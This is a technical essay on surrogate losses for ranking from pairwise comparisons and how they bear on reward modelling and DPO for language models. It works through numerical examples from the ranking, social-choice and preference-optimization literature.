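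*A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014) shows that Borda counting and maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry both converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition strictly weaker than the Bradley–Terry assumption. It describes the maximum likelihood result as more surprising, since the method then works on data that violate its model. The paper also proposes a method based on support vector machines that converges under an even weaker condition.

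### Whether any convex loss would do

The common surrogates failed on one example, which leaves open whether a different convex loss could succeed in every case. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) extend negative results they first published in 2010. They consider systems, such as search engines, that rank a set of items for each query. People give weighted preferences between items, and the true loss is the total weight of the preferences that the ranking contradicts.

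Finding the scores with the lowest expected loss is NP-hard. Computers can minimise most convex functions quickly, so no convex surrogate can always lead to the best ranking unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms.

This argument concerns large sets of items with awkward preferences. Three items have only six possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, so a computer can check them all. Kemeny's rule, from voting theory, chooses the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* lists several fast methods for approximating it, including one that can get as close to the optimum as the user likes. So when the same few items come up repeatedly, one can estimate the win rates and search for the best order without a surrogate.

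Duchi and colleagues also show that convex surrogates fail on problems where finding the best order is easy. They define a low-noise condition that makes long-range preferences at least as strong as the short-range ones would suggest. If wins exceed losses for A against B and for B against C, then A's net wins against C must be at least the sum of the other two. The following invented data satisfy it:

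| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first item | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| B against C | 200 | 198 | 196 |
| A against C | 1,000 | 700 | 400 |

The net wins of A against C are 400, above 40 + 196 = 236, and the best order is A, B, C. The logistic loss gives scores of 1.03 for A, 1.39 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first again. Here the mistake comes from the uneven numbers of comparisons. A has more net wins against C than B does because people compared A with C five times as often, but the logistic loss favors B for its higher win percentage against C. If each pair had been compared equally often, the condition would be enough for the logistic loss, because an item that beats another would also have the higher total win rate.

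The theorem of Duchi and colleagues covers every surrogate that sums a convex function of the score differences, weighting each term by the strength of the preference and giving absent preferences no weight. A second theorem covers losses whose margin grows with the strength of the preference. Minimizing either kind of loss can fail to produce the best ranking, even when noise is low.

(Their low-noise condition is different from the one with the same name in the 2014 paper on rank aggregation. Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 with equal numbers of comparisons violate it, because the net win rates are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, and 0.76 is less than 0.92.)

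### Cyclic preferences

In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari prove that no convex surrogate is calibrated for the total number of contradicted preferences. The result no longer depends on restricting the form of the loss or on unproved beliefs about NP-hardness, and the proof needs only three items and a preference cycle.

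Suppose that 20 per cent of judges rank all three items as A, B, C, and the other 80 per cent say only that C is better than A. More judges then favour A over B than the reverse, more favour B over C, and more favour C over A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. The expected numbers of contradicted preferences per judge are:

| Order | Contradicted preferences |
|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0.4 |
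| C, A, B | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 |
| A, B, C | 0.8 |

The two remaining orders, A, C, B and B, A, C, both have a loss of 1.0, so the best orders are B, C, A and C, A, B. A calibrated surrogate must have nearly optimal scores that produce each of them. If the surrogate is convex, every mixture of two nearly optimal sets of scores is also nearly optimal. As the mixture shifts from scores with B at the top to scores with B at the bottom, B and C must have equal scores at some point. Breaking that tie one way or the other gives two orders that differ only in the positions of B and C. The two best orders do not form such a pair, so at least one of these orders has a higher true loss, even though the scores that produce it are nearly optimal for the surrogate.

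B has as many wins as losses, both with the same weight, so the likelihood equation for the logistic loss puts B's score exactly halfway between the other two. The fitted scores are 0.76 for C, 0.38 for B and 0 for A. This gives the order C, B, A, which contradicts 50% more preferences than either of the two best orders. The learner would still choose C, B, A if slightly different percentages broke the tie between the two best orders, because the logistic scores would barely move.

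Dropping convexity can make a surrogate harder to optimise. In *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, Usunier and Calauzènes show that if any convex method is consistent for a ranking problem, meaning that it reaches the lowest true risk in the limit, then a method based on regression is consistent too. Where regression is not consistent, every consistent surrogate has, on some data, local minima in which an optimisation algorithm can get stuck.

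The impossibility also depends on the true loss. Discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines, adds up the relevance of the listed items and gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Several convex surrogates are calibrated for it, because the best list sorts items by an average relevance that a learner can estimate separately for each item. This suggests Duchi and colleagues' remedy of combining many people's partial judgements about a query into a complete set of relevance scores before training. The difficulty then moves to combining the judgements, because the method used determines which item counts as most relevant. In the 55–55–99 example, that item is B under win rates and A under the majority order.

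Expected reciprocal rank, another search measure, models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory result. Duchi and colleagues find convex surrogates that work for it when each item's relevance is independent of the others', but Calauzènes and colleagues show that none works in general. In one of their cases (the percentages here are illustrative), 60 per cent of users want page A or page B and the other 40 per cent want only page C. A and B are equally good pages, but the best lists, A, C, B and B, C, A, put C between them because a user who is not satisfied by the first page probably wants C.

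### When the items have labels

The results are more encouraging when the pairs come from labels on single items. For example, a hospital may want to rank patients so that those with a disease come before those without it. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counted as half. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, ask which pairwise surrogates are consistent for AUC.

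Gao and Zhou prove that a surrogate Φ is consistent if it is convex, differentiable everywhere and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet this condition, and so does the squared hinge, max(0, 1 − t)². The squared loss does not, because it rises beyond a margin of 1. The ordinary hinge is not differentiable at a margin of 1, and they show that it is inconsistent, although it is calibrated for a single decision.

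Their result for the logistic loss seems to conflict with the 55–55–99 example, but labels rule out data of that kind. Let η(x) be the probability that patient x has the disease. Among pairs in which exactly one of the patients x and x′ has it, the odds that x is the one are

η(x)(1 − η(x′)) / [η(x′)(1 − η(x))].

The logarithm of this expression is the log-odds of η(x) minus the log-odds of η(x′). So these pairs follow a Bradley–Terry model for any population, with the log-odds of disease as the scores. Gao and Zhou use this property to derive upper bounds on the true excess risk. If the surrogate excess risk is 0.01, for example, the true excess risk is at most 0.10 for the exponential loss and 0.20 for the logistic loss with natural logarithms.

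The hinge loss fails because the score difference that minimizes it for a pair is always 1, however strong or weak the preference. Gao and Zhou give conditions for a three-patient counterexample. Disease probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 meet these conditions if the three kinds of patient are equally common. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank the patients correctly and have a total hinge loss of 1.06 before dividing by the number of pairs. Scores of 0, 0 and 1 have the minimum total, 1.04, but tie the patients at 0.4 and 0.5. Among pairs of different kinds of patient, the tie gives a misranking loss of 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the correct order.

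The failure disappears if every patient's features determine the diagnosis. Every patient with the disease can then score at least 1 above every patient without it, so the hinge risk can reach zero, and by Gao and Zhou's bound the misranking loss then goes to zero too. Rounding off the corner of the hinge, even slightly, restores consistency even when the features don't determine the diagnosis.

Since the log-odds of disease give the right order, a hospital with labels can rank patients without using pairs. Gao and Zhou prove that minimising the exponential loss on single patients also minimises the pairwise exponential loss in the limit. Knowing only who is above and below a threshold is not enough, because, as Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond Surrogates*, a rule with the best possible accuracy can still order the patients on each side badly. They also show that AUC and measures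 that emphasise the top of the list have the same best orders, but that the measures can move in opposite directions before training reaches one. For example, a model may raise its AUC by improving the order at the bottom of the list while the top gets worse.

### Raters who disagree

So far, the percentages could describe one indecisive person or a divided population. For a divided population, "the preferred order" may have no single meaning. Suppose that three groups of raters each follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with these scores:

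| Group | Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 36% | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 10% | 0 | 4 | 60 |

Pooling the groups' answers gives a 53 per cent preference for A over B, 55 per cent for A over C, and 88 per cent for B over C, with log-odds of 0.13, 0.19 and 2.03. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over C would equal the sum of the other two, 2.16, so the pooled data do not follow one even though every group does. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of them. This is because averaging the groups' choice probabilities is different from computing one probability from their average scores.

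The three items each win under a different standard:

| Standard | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 1.08 | 1.35 | 0.57 | B |
| Average score | 4.32 | 5.44 | 7.44 | C |

One has to choose the true loss before asking whether a surrogate changes the decision, and each of the three standards is reasonable for some purpose. Someone who wants to predict a random rater's choice between two items should minimise the misranking loss, which favours A. Someone who will offer the item against a random alternative should care about its win rate and choose B. If the item is a policy that everyone has to live with, the strength of the third group's preference may count for more, which favours C. When the pairs are equally common, the logistic loss returns B in all three cases, so it is a good surrogate only for someone who wants the Borda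 winner.

Shirali and colleagues argue for ranking items by their average score. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of that group's choices, and it doesn't change the ranking by average score, since every item's average rises by the same amount. But if items are ranked by the score of their least satisfied group, the addition can change which item comes first, because a different group may then be the least satisfied. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores (plus a constant) avoid this dependence on arbitrary numbers, and they ordinarily see no reason to weight people unequally.

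The argument for averaging scores assumes that one person's scores can be compared with another's. In a Bradley–Terry model, the scale depends on how consistently a rater chooses, so a difference of 4 means that the rater picks the higher-scored option 98 per cent of the time. A careless rater will have smaller differences than a careful one with equally strong feelings, and will count for less in the average. Someone who thinks that each person should have an equal say, however strong their preferences, has a reason to prefer majorities or Borda counts.

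### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Even if the goal is to rank by average score, pooled comparisons can't recover that average. In the example, if the third group's score for C drops from 60 to 12, every pooled percentage changes by less than 0.01 points, because that group still chooses C almost every time. Yet C's average falls from 7.44 to 2.64, which moves it from first place to last. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average can't be learned from anonymous data, and credit earlier versions of the observation to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell and to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang.

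Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell describe these as problems of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but the learner doesn't see, such as the group a rater belongs to. Shirali and colleagues adapt the earlier result on Borda counts to DPO. With unlimited data, the scores implied by a DPO policy rank responses by their win rate against the responses in the dataset.

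The ranking therefore depends on the dataset's mix of responses, as it did in the 55–55–99 example. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equally large groups. One group scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5.0 and 4.0, so the second response has the highest. If the first two responses are equally common, raising the third one's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 per cent moves the first response to the top of the ranking. This occurs even with infinite data, so collecting more would not undo it.

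Pooling can also favour a compromise that few people feel strongly about. In another of their examples, a third of raters score short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, another third score them 4, 1 and 0, and the rest score them 0, 1 and 0. The averages are 1.33, 1 and 1.33, so medium summaries have the lowest average. But raters choose medium over each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, so medium summaries win both the Borda count and the majority vote. Whether this is a fault again depends on the standard, since a defender of majority voting would say that medium is the right answer.

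Shirali and colleagues look for the same effect in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and other respondents, and treated the four possible answers as the items to rank. The Borda count ranks the third answer first, although it is only the second or third choice of each group. The average score ranks the last answer, "not at all likely", first. A moderate change in how often each alternative appears also changes the Borda winner. In this example, real differences between groups are large enough for the standards to disagree, but the researchers inferred the scores from a choice model, and the survey did not ask anyone to compare the answers.

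Social choice theory measures the loss from lacking this information by distortion, which is the best average utility available divided by the average utility of the option chosen, in the worst case that the rule allows. In the three-group example, the Borda winner gives a ratio of 7.44/5.44, or about 1.4. If the third group scored C at 600 instead of 60, the ratio would be more than 11, but the pooled comparisons would not change. According to Mohri and Zhong, Gölz and colleagues (2026) show that DPO has high distortion when it aggregates diverse preferences, because it effectively acts as a Borda count.

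### Learning the average with more information

Knowing something about who made each comparison helps. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO's loss with a method that needs only pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person, without knowing which group that person belongs to. The correction is approximate, accounting for the leading part of the error that comes from treating everyone as alike.

An exact method exists if one member of every group labels every pair. Its loss uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree, which sounds like an odd way to learn about disagreement. A rater whose scores for two items differ by Δ has odds of e^Δ of choosing the first. If the raters choose independently, multiplying these odds gives

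P(all choose the first) / P(all choose the second) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃).

The log-odds of a unanimous choice are thus the sum of the groups' score differences. When the groups are equally large, this sum is three times the difference in average score. Unanimous choices follow a Bradley–Terry model even though pooled choices do not, so minimizing the logistic loss on unanimous choices gives the right order.

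For short against medium summaries, the differences are −1, 3 and −1, which sum to 1. All three raters choose short 6.9 per cent of the time and medium 2.5 per cent of the time. Short therefore wins 73 per cent of the unanimous comparisons, although medium wins a slight majority of all individual choices. The method recovers the order of the averages, but it discards more than 90 per cent of the comparisons, even though three raters had to label each one.

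Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent loss for training a policy directly on such data must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. Such a loss wastes more of the data as groups are added or their preferences diverge, because unanimity becomes rarer. They propose fitting a separate reward model for each group instead of training the policy directly. This uses all the comparisons and allows the scores to be averaged afterwards, but it requires training and storing several models.

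## Reward models and policies: whether order is enough

Developers collect comparisons to change what a language model writes. They therefore need a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and not just a ranking of the responses. Two surrogates can rank the responses identically and still lead to different policies.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older of two routes from comparisons to a policy. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their choices by minimising the logistic loss. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the policy's responses, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, known as the reference model. The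 penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model was fitted to, because the reward model is accurate only for similar responses, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response.

DPO, the newer method, replaces the last two steps with a single loss on the policy's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning for summarising, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

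### Deriving the DPO loss

Fix a prompt. Let r(a) be the reward of response a, π(a) the probability that the policy gives it, and π_ref(a) its probability under the reference model. The reinforcement learning step maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β is the penalty weight. The two sums combine into

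−β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β))].

The terms π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) generally don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it to get a proper policy,

π*(a) = π_ref(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. β ln Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and any other policy has an objective lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

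Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round this by solving for the reward instead:

r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β ln Z is the same for both, so it cancels. If people prefer a to b, the negative log-probability of that comparison is

ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d = β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)).

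This is the DPO loss, which is the logistic surrogate with d as the difference of scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty is now implicit in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under this change of variables, every reward function corresponds to some policy, apart from a constant added to every reward for a prompt. Such a constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

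Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by 1/(1 + e^d). A pair that the policy orders correctly with d = 2 gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair it orders wrongly with d = −2 gets 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### Order and gaps

Other surrogates can replace the logistic loss on either route. How developers use the reward determines which of its features a surrogate must preserve.

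Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it uses only the order of the rewards. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, best-of-2 returns the one with the higher reward 75 per cent of the time, however large the difference.

A penalised policy depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If two responses are equally likely under the reference, β = 1 and the true gap is 1, the odds of the better response are e to 1, so the best policy picks it 73 per cent of the time. A reward model that keeps the order but doubles the gap raises this to 88 per cent. The squared loss also keeps the order but fits a gap of only 0.46, which gives 61 per cent.

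The table compares several losses on two such prompts, with true gaps of 1 and 2. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited, and each loss can fit the two gaps separately.

| Loss | Fitted gap (true gap 1) | Better response chosen | Fitted gap (true gap 2) | Better response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 73% |
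| Squared | 0.46 | 61% | 0.76 | 68% |
| Hinge | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| Sigmoid | unlimited | 100% | unlimited | 100% |

The exponential loss halves every reward gap, so halving the penalty weight restores the right policy. No single weight works for the squared loss. A weight of 0.46 gives the correct 73 per cent on the first prompt, but 84 per cent instead of 88 on the second. The hinge loss gives the same gap to a slight preference and a strong one. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so minimizing it makes the gap grow without limit and the penalty loses its influence.

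These errors lower the penalised objective. On the first prompt, the squared-loss policy falls 0.033 short of the maximum, and the policy with the doubled gap falls 0.067 short. The reference model falls 0.120 short.

Errors in the reward gap between two responses matter most when the gap is about as large as the penalty weight β. With β = 0.1 and a true gap of 1, the policy chooses the better response at least 99 per cent of the time under both the logistic and squared losses. With a true gap of 0.1, it does so 73 per cent of the time under the logistic loss and 62 per cent under the squared loss.

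### The case for order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to be order consistent, meaning that it ranks responses as the true reward does and is therefore an increasing transformation of it. They say that the transformation may change the predicted preference probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". The quoted claim is correct for best-of-N sampling but wrong for a penalised policy, as the table shows.

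One alternative to the Bradley–Terry model trains a classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether that response won its comparison. The log-odds of winning then serve as the reward. This lets developers use any standard classifier, but it distorts the gaps between rewards. With two responses and a true gap of 1, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent, so their log-odds are 1 and −1 and the fitted gap is 2. With three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, compared equally often, the log-odds are 1.42, 0 and −1.42, so a true gap of 1 becomes 1.42. The order is right in both cases, but because the distortion depends on the alternatives, no single change to the penalty weight can correct it for every prompt.

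To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues did 12,960 runs, one for each combination of six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation error, three reward model designs, four amounts of data and five random seeds. The language models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning, and the datasets covered helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model simulated the human annotators and also supplied the true reward. The three reward model designs were a Bradley–Terry neural network, a neural network classifier and a classifier built from a set of decision trees.

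The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as annotation errors increased, although the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' overall result is strong because the simulated annotators chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the Bradley–Terry model had the right form throughout. But Sun and colleagues scored every reward model by best-of-500 sampling, which ignores the gaps between rewards. Their experiments support order consistency for that use but did not test penalised policies.

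Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts. Neither best-of-N sampling nor a penalised policy requires comparing answers to different questions, yet training on these comparisons improved the reward models. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were close in quality. When they built pairs from the two middle-ranked of ten responses, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they used the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts made little difference.

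### What the right order guarantees

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to penalised policies. Its first theorem shows that the penalised policy has a higher expected true reward than the reference model, whatever the penalty weight, if the fitted reward orders the responses correctly, the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and the true rewards are not all equal.

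One of their proofs uses the ratio w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a), which averages 1 under the reference. The policy's expected true reward minus the reference's is the covariance, under the reference, between the true reward and w. A higher fitted reward means a higher w, so if the fitted reward orders the responses correctly, w rises with the true reward and the covariance is positive. In the two-response example, w is 1.46 for the better response and 0.54 for the other, and the expected true reward rises by 0.23.

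This guarantees only that the policy beats the reference on expected reward, by an unspecified amount. The policy may still do worse once the penalty is included. If the true rewards are 1 and 0 and a surrogate stretches the gap between them to 10, the policy almost always picks the better response. Its expected reward is then 1.00, but subtracting the penalty of 0.69 leaves 0.31, while the reference scores 0.50. Any fitted gap above about 2.5 makes the policy worse than the reference on this measure.

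In their second theorem, Nishimori and colleagues state that minimising any calibrated loss gives a reward that ranks responses in the right order. They assume only that the majority prefers the response with the higher true reward and that every pair has a chance of appearing in the data. The 55–55–99 example is a counterexample. The majority ranks A first but the logistic loss ranks B first, even though the logistic loss is calibrated and true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C agree with all three majorities.

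The proof fails because it applies a result of Bartlett and colleagues that requires the surrogate risk to approach its minimum over all functions of a pair. Nishimori and colleagues take the minimum only over differences of rewards, and this minimum can be higher.

The promised policy improvement can also fail. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, its expected true reward is 1.33. With β = 0.1, the value Nishimori and colleagues use in their language-model experiments, the policy based on the fitted scores picks B more than 99 per cent of the time and has an expected true reward of 1.01.

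The result holds for the logistic loss under stronger assumptions. The probability of preferring one response to another must always rise with the reward gap between them, and both responses in each pair must be drawn at random from the same pool. A response with a higher reward then wins more often against every opponent. Minimizing the logistic loss ranks responses by their win rate against the pool, so an unrestricted reward model gets the order right even if preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

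Recovering the gaps between rewards is harder. Nishimori and colleagues list the logistic, exponential and squared losses as ones from which the exact reward can be recovered. For the squared loss, this holds if each pair has its own score, as in the table of fitted gaps, but fails when three responses must share a single set of scores. If the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and all pairs are equally common, the squared loss fits a gap of 0.41 between neighbouring responses. Converting the fitted gaps back to reward gaps through the preference probabilities gives 0.87 instead of 1 between neighbours, and 2.29 instead of 2 between the first and last responses.

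Their experiments suggest that losing the gaps need not hurt in practice. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two preference datasets and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the fine-tuned model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. Their main concern is label noise, but they also tested without adding any. In those tests, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 85.8 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 63.3 per cent on the other, against 84.5 and 60.3 per cent for DPO. But each run made only one pass over the data, so the gaps had little time to grow, and a win rate does not include the penalty.

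### When the link is wrong

A link function turns a reward gap into a preference probability, and DPO assumes that this function is logistic. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, asks whether a learner can find the best policy without assuming a particular link. The preference probability must still depend only on the reward gap and increase with it. This assumption excludes the 55–55–99 preferences, because A would have to beat C at least as often as B does.

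In one of the links Kallus tests, the preference probability for a gap u is the average of σ(4(u − 1.5)) and σ(4(u + 1.5)), where σ is the logistic function, as if half of the raters strongly favoured whichever response came first and the other half whichever came second. A gap of 1 then produces a 56 per cent preference, and a gap of 2 a 94 per cent preference. On the logistic scale, these preferences correspond to gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the larger gap appears more than eleven times the smaller instead of twice.

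Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference, measured by average divergence, instead of fixing the penalty weight. The overall scale of the rewards then no longer matters, because the limit on divergence sets it, but the ratio of the reward gaps still does. Suppose the better response is worth 1 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, the worse response is always worth zero, and the reference picks each equally often. At an average divergence of 0.22, the best policy picks the better response 73 and 88 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 1.25. The policy from the logistic fit picks it 56 and 93 per cent of the time, for an average of 1.20. The reference gets 0.75, so the wrong link loses about 8 per cent of the possible gain, even though the order is right on every prompt.

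Learning the true ratio requires prompts with at least three responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 56 per cent of the time, B to C 56 per cent of the time, and A to C 94 per cent of the time. The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two, so a 94 per cent preference must correspond to twice the gap of a 56 per cent preference. With only two responses per prompt, any increasing transformation of the gaps fits the data equally well once the link is adjusted. Kallus proves that three or more responses are enough if the comparisons cover a rich enough range of gaps and the policy class contains the best policy.

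Kallus develops three learning methods:

- Profiled SPO fits the policy and an increasing link together. It converges to the best policy, but without a known rate.
- Orthogonalized SPO estimates the link from how often people prefer responses at each fitted gap. Errors in this estimate enter the bound on the policy's error only as squares, so a rough estimate will do.
- Ranking SPO avoids the link by comparing pairs of pairs. A correct gap should usually be larger when the first response won than when it lost.

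The practical version of Ranking SPO, pairs-of-pairs DPO, reintroduces a surrogate by replacing the count of misordered pairs of pairs with a logistic loss. The convergence theorem applies only to the count. If the policy can set every gap separately, minimising the logistic loss gives the log-odds of each preference, exactly as DPO does. Any extra robustness must therefore come from how gaps constrain one another across responses or prompts.

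In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, all the methods performed well when the link was logistic. As the link moved further from logistic, both DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO got worse, though pairs-of-pairs DPO was somewhat more robust to small departures. Orthogonalized SPO performed best throughout. Profiled SPO performed less well than orthogonalized SPO but was barely affected by the link.

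Kallus then fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using a separate reward model as the true reward and the same artificial links. The pattern was similar but noisier, with only four replications, and pairs-of-pairs DPO balanced simplicity and robustness well. To adjust the divergence after training, Kallus mixes the trained and reference models' scores at each token. This only approximates the intended policy over whole responses, because it doesn't account for how an early token changes the total weight of its continuations. Neither experiment measures how far real people's preferences depart from a logistic link.

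### How far Theorem 8.3 reaches

Mohri and Zhong claim a more general equivalence between penalised reward maximisation and ranking. In their Theorem 8.3, Φ can be any convex surrogate and the penalty can be any member of a broad family that includes the KL divergence. They assume that people prefer a response whose reward is higher by u with probability exp(−Φ(u)), and conclude that minimising Φ on the policy's score differences gives the best penalised policy.

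The proof follows the DPO derivation. Under the assumption, Φ(u) is the negative log-probability of a comparison, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. The constant for each prompt cancels as before.

However, one of the two responses has to win, so exp(−Φ(u)) and exp(−Φ(−u)) must add up to 1 for every gap. For most of the common surrogates they don't:

| Loss | Sum at u = 0 | Sum at u = 1 | Sum at u = 2 |
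|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (natural logs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 0.74 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Squared | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| Exponential | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

No possible preferences satisfy the assumption for the last three losses, so the theorem never applies to them. It does apply to some losses besides the logistic. If F is the distribution function of symmetric noise, then F(u) + F(−u) = 1, and the loss −ln F(u) qualifies whenever it is convex, as it is for normally distributed noise. But the theorem applies to each such loss only if preferences follow that loss's own link, so a developer can't use it to justify changing the loss while people's preferences stay the same.

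The assumption is also stricter than it needs to be. The base-2 logistic loss has the same minimiser as the natural-log version, but its sum at u = 0 is 0.74. What the conclusion needs is that the true gap minimises the expected loss for each pair. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the required link for a differentiable surrogate:

P(preferred | gap u) = Φ′(−u) / (Φ′(u) + Φ′(−u)).

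The link that converts a reward gap u into a preference probability is σ(u) for the logistic loss, σ(2u) for the exponential loss, and (1 + u)/2 for the squared loss. The squared-loss link gives a valid probability only when u is between −1 and 1. The hinge loss has no suitable link because it can't recover gaps of different sizes.

In Mohri and Zhong's proof, the penalty determines only how rewards translate into policy scores, and the loss comes from the assumed preferences. Yet they list a surrogate beside each penalty, as if the penalty determined the loss. They put the squared loss of identity preference optimization (IPO) beside a squared-distance penalty, but later remark that IPO keeps the KL form of the scores. The proof also doesn't account for the fact that probabilities can't be negative. A KL penalty keeps every probability positive, but with a squared-distance penalty the best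 policy may give some responses zero probability, and the equation linking rewards to scores then fails. Kallus excludes such penalties by assumption.

A squared loss can be the right choice when the goal is a high win rate. If both responses in each pair are drawn at random from the same pool, the gap it fits is twice the difference between their win rates against that pool. An unrestricted policy trained with it therefore maximises twice its win rate minus the penalty, whatever the link function. In the two-response example, the win rates are 0.616 and 0.384, counting a draw against an identical response as half a win, and the fitted gap is 0.46. The policy that picks the better response 61 per cent of the time is right for a developer who values twice the win rate, while the 73 per cent policy is right for one who values the Bradley–Terry reward.

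## Limited networks and training that stops short of the minimum

The policies in the last comparisons minimised their losses exactly, and most could give any response any probability. Real language models have limited networks, and developers stop training them before the loss reaches its minimum. Mohri and Zhong argue that the standard surrogates then have no useful guarantee. Their Theorem 4.3 concerns H-consistency bounds, which limit the true excess risk within a class of functions H. They state that for classes they consider typical of neural networks, no such bound can rule out getting every pair wrong.

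### A pair the model can barely separate

The theorem makes three assumptions about H. First, for any pair of responses, some function in H ranks the preferred one higher. Second, H contains the zero function, which gives every response a score of 0. Third, H is "equicontinuous", which here means that for any ε > 0, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every function in H.

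The proof uses a single pair of this kind. Suppose that all the data consist of that pair, and that everyone prefers the second response. Take the logistic loss used in DPO, ln(1 + e^(−βu)), where u is the preferred response's score minus the other's. With β = 0.1 and a largest possible difference of 0.01, the losses are:

| Scores | Misranking loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ahead by 0.01 | 0 | 0.6926 |
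| Tie | 1 | 0.6931 |
| Preferred response behind by 0.01 | 1 | 0.6936 |

The zero function produces a tie, which counts as an error under Mohri and Zhong's rule. Its surrogate excess is 0.0005, but its true excess is 1. Choosing a pair with a small enough ε brings the surrogate excess arbitrarily close to zero, while the true excess stays at 1. Any upper bound on the true excess that holds for all distributions must therefore be at least 1, even when the surrogate excess is tiny, and such a bound is uninformative because the misranking loss never exceeds 1.

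The convention for ties shortens the proof but isn't essential. A model that ranks the two responses in the wrong order by 0.01 has a surrogate excess of just 0.001.

The negative result depends more on the definition of equicontinuity. In the usual definition, inputs that are close enough together get similar scores from every function in the class. Mohri and Zhong's version requires only that one hard-to-separate pair exists for each ε. They call this a weaker condition, which makes the negative result stronger. They also say it means that the class can produce arbitrarily small differences, but the proof requires the stronger condition that no function in the class produces a large difference on the chosen pair.

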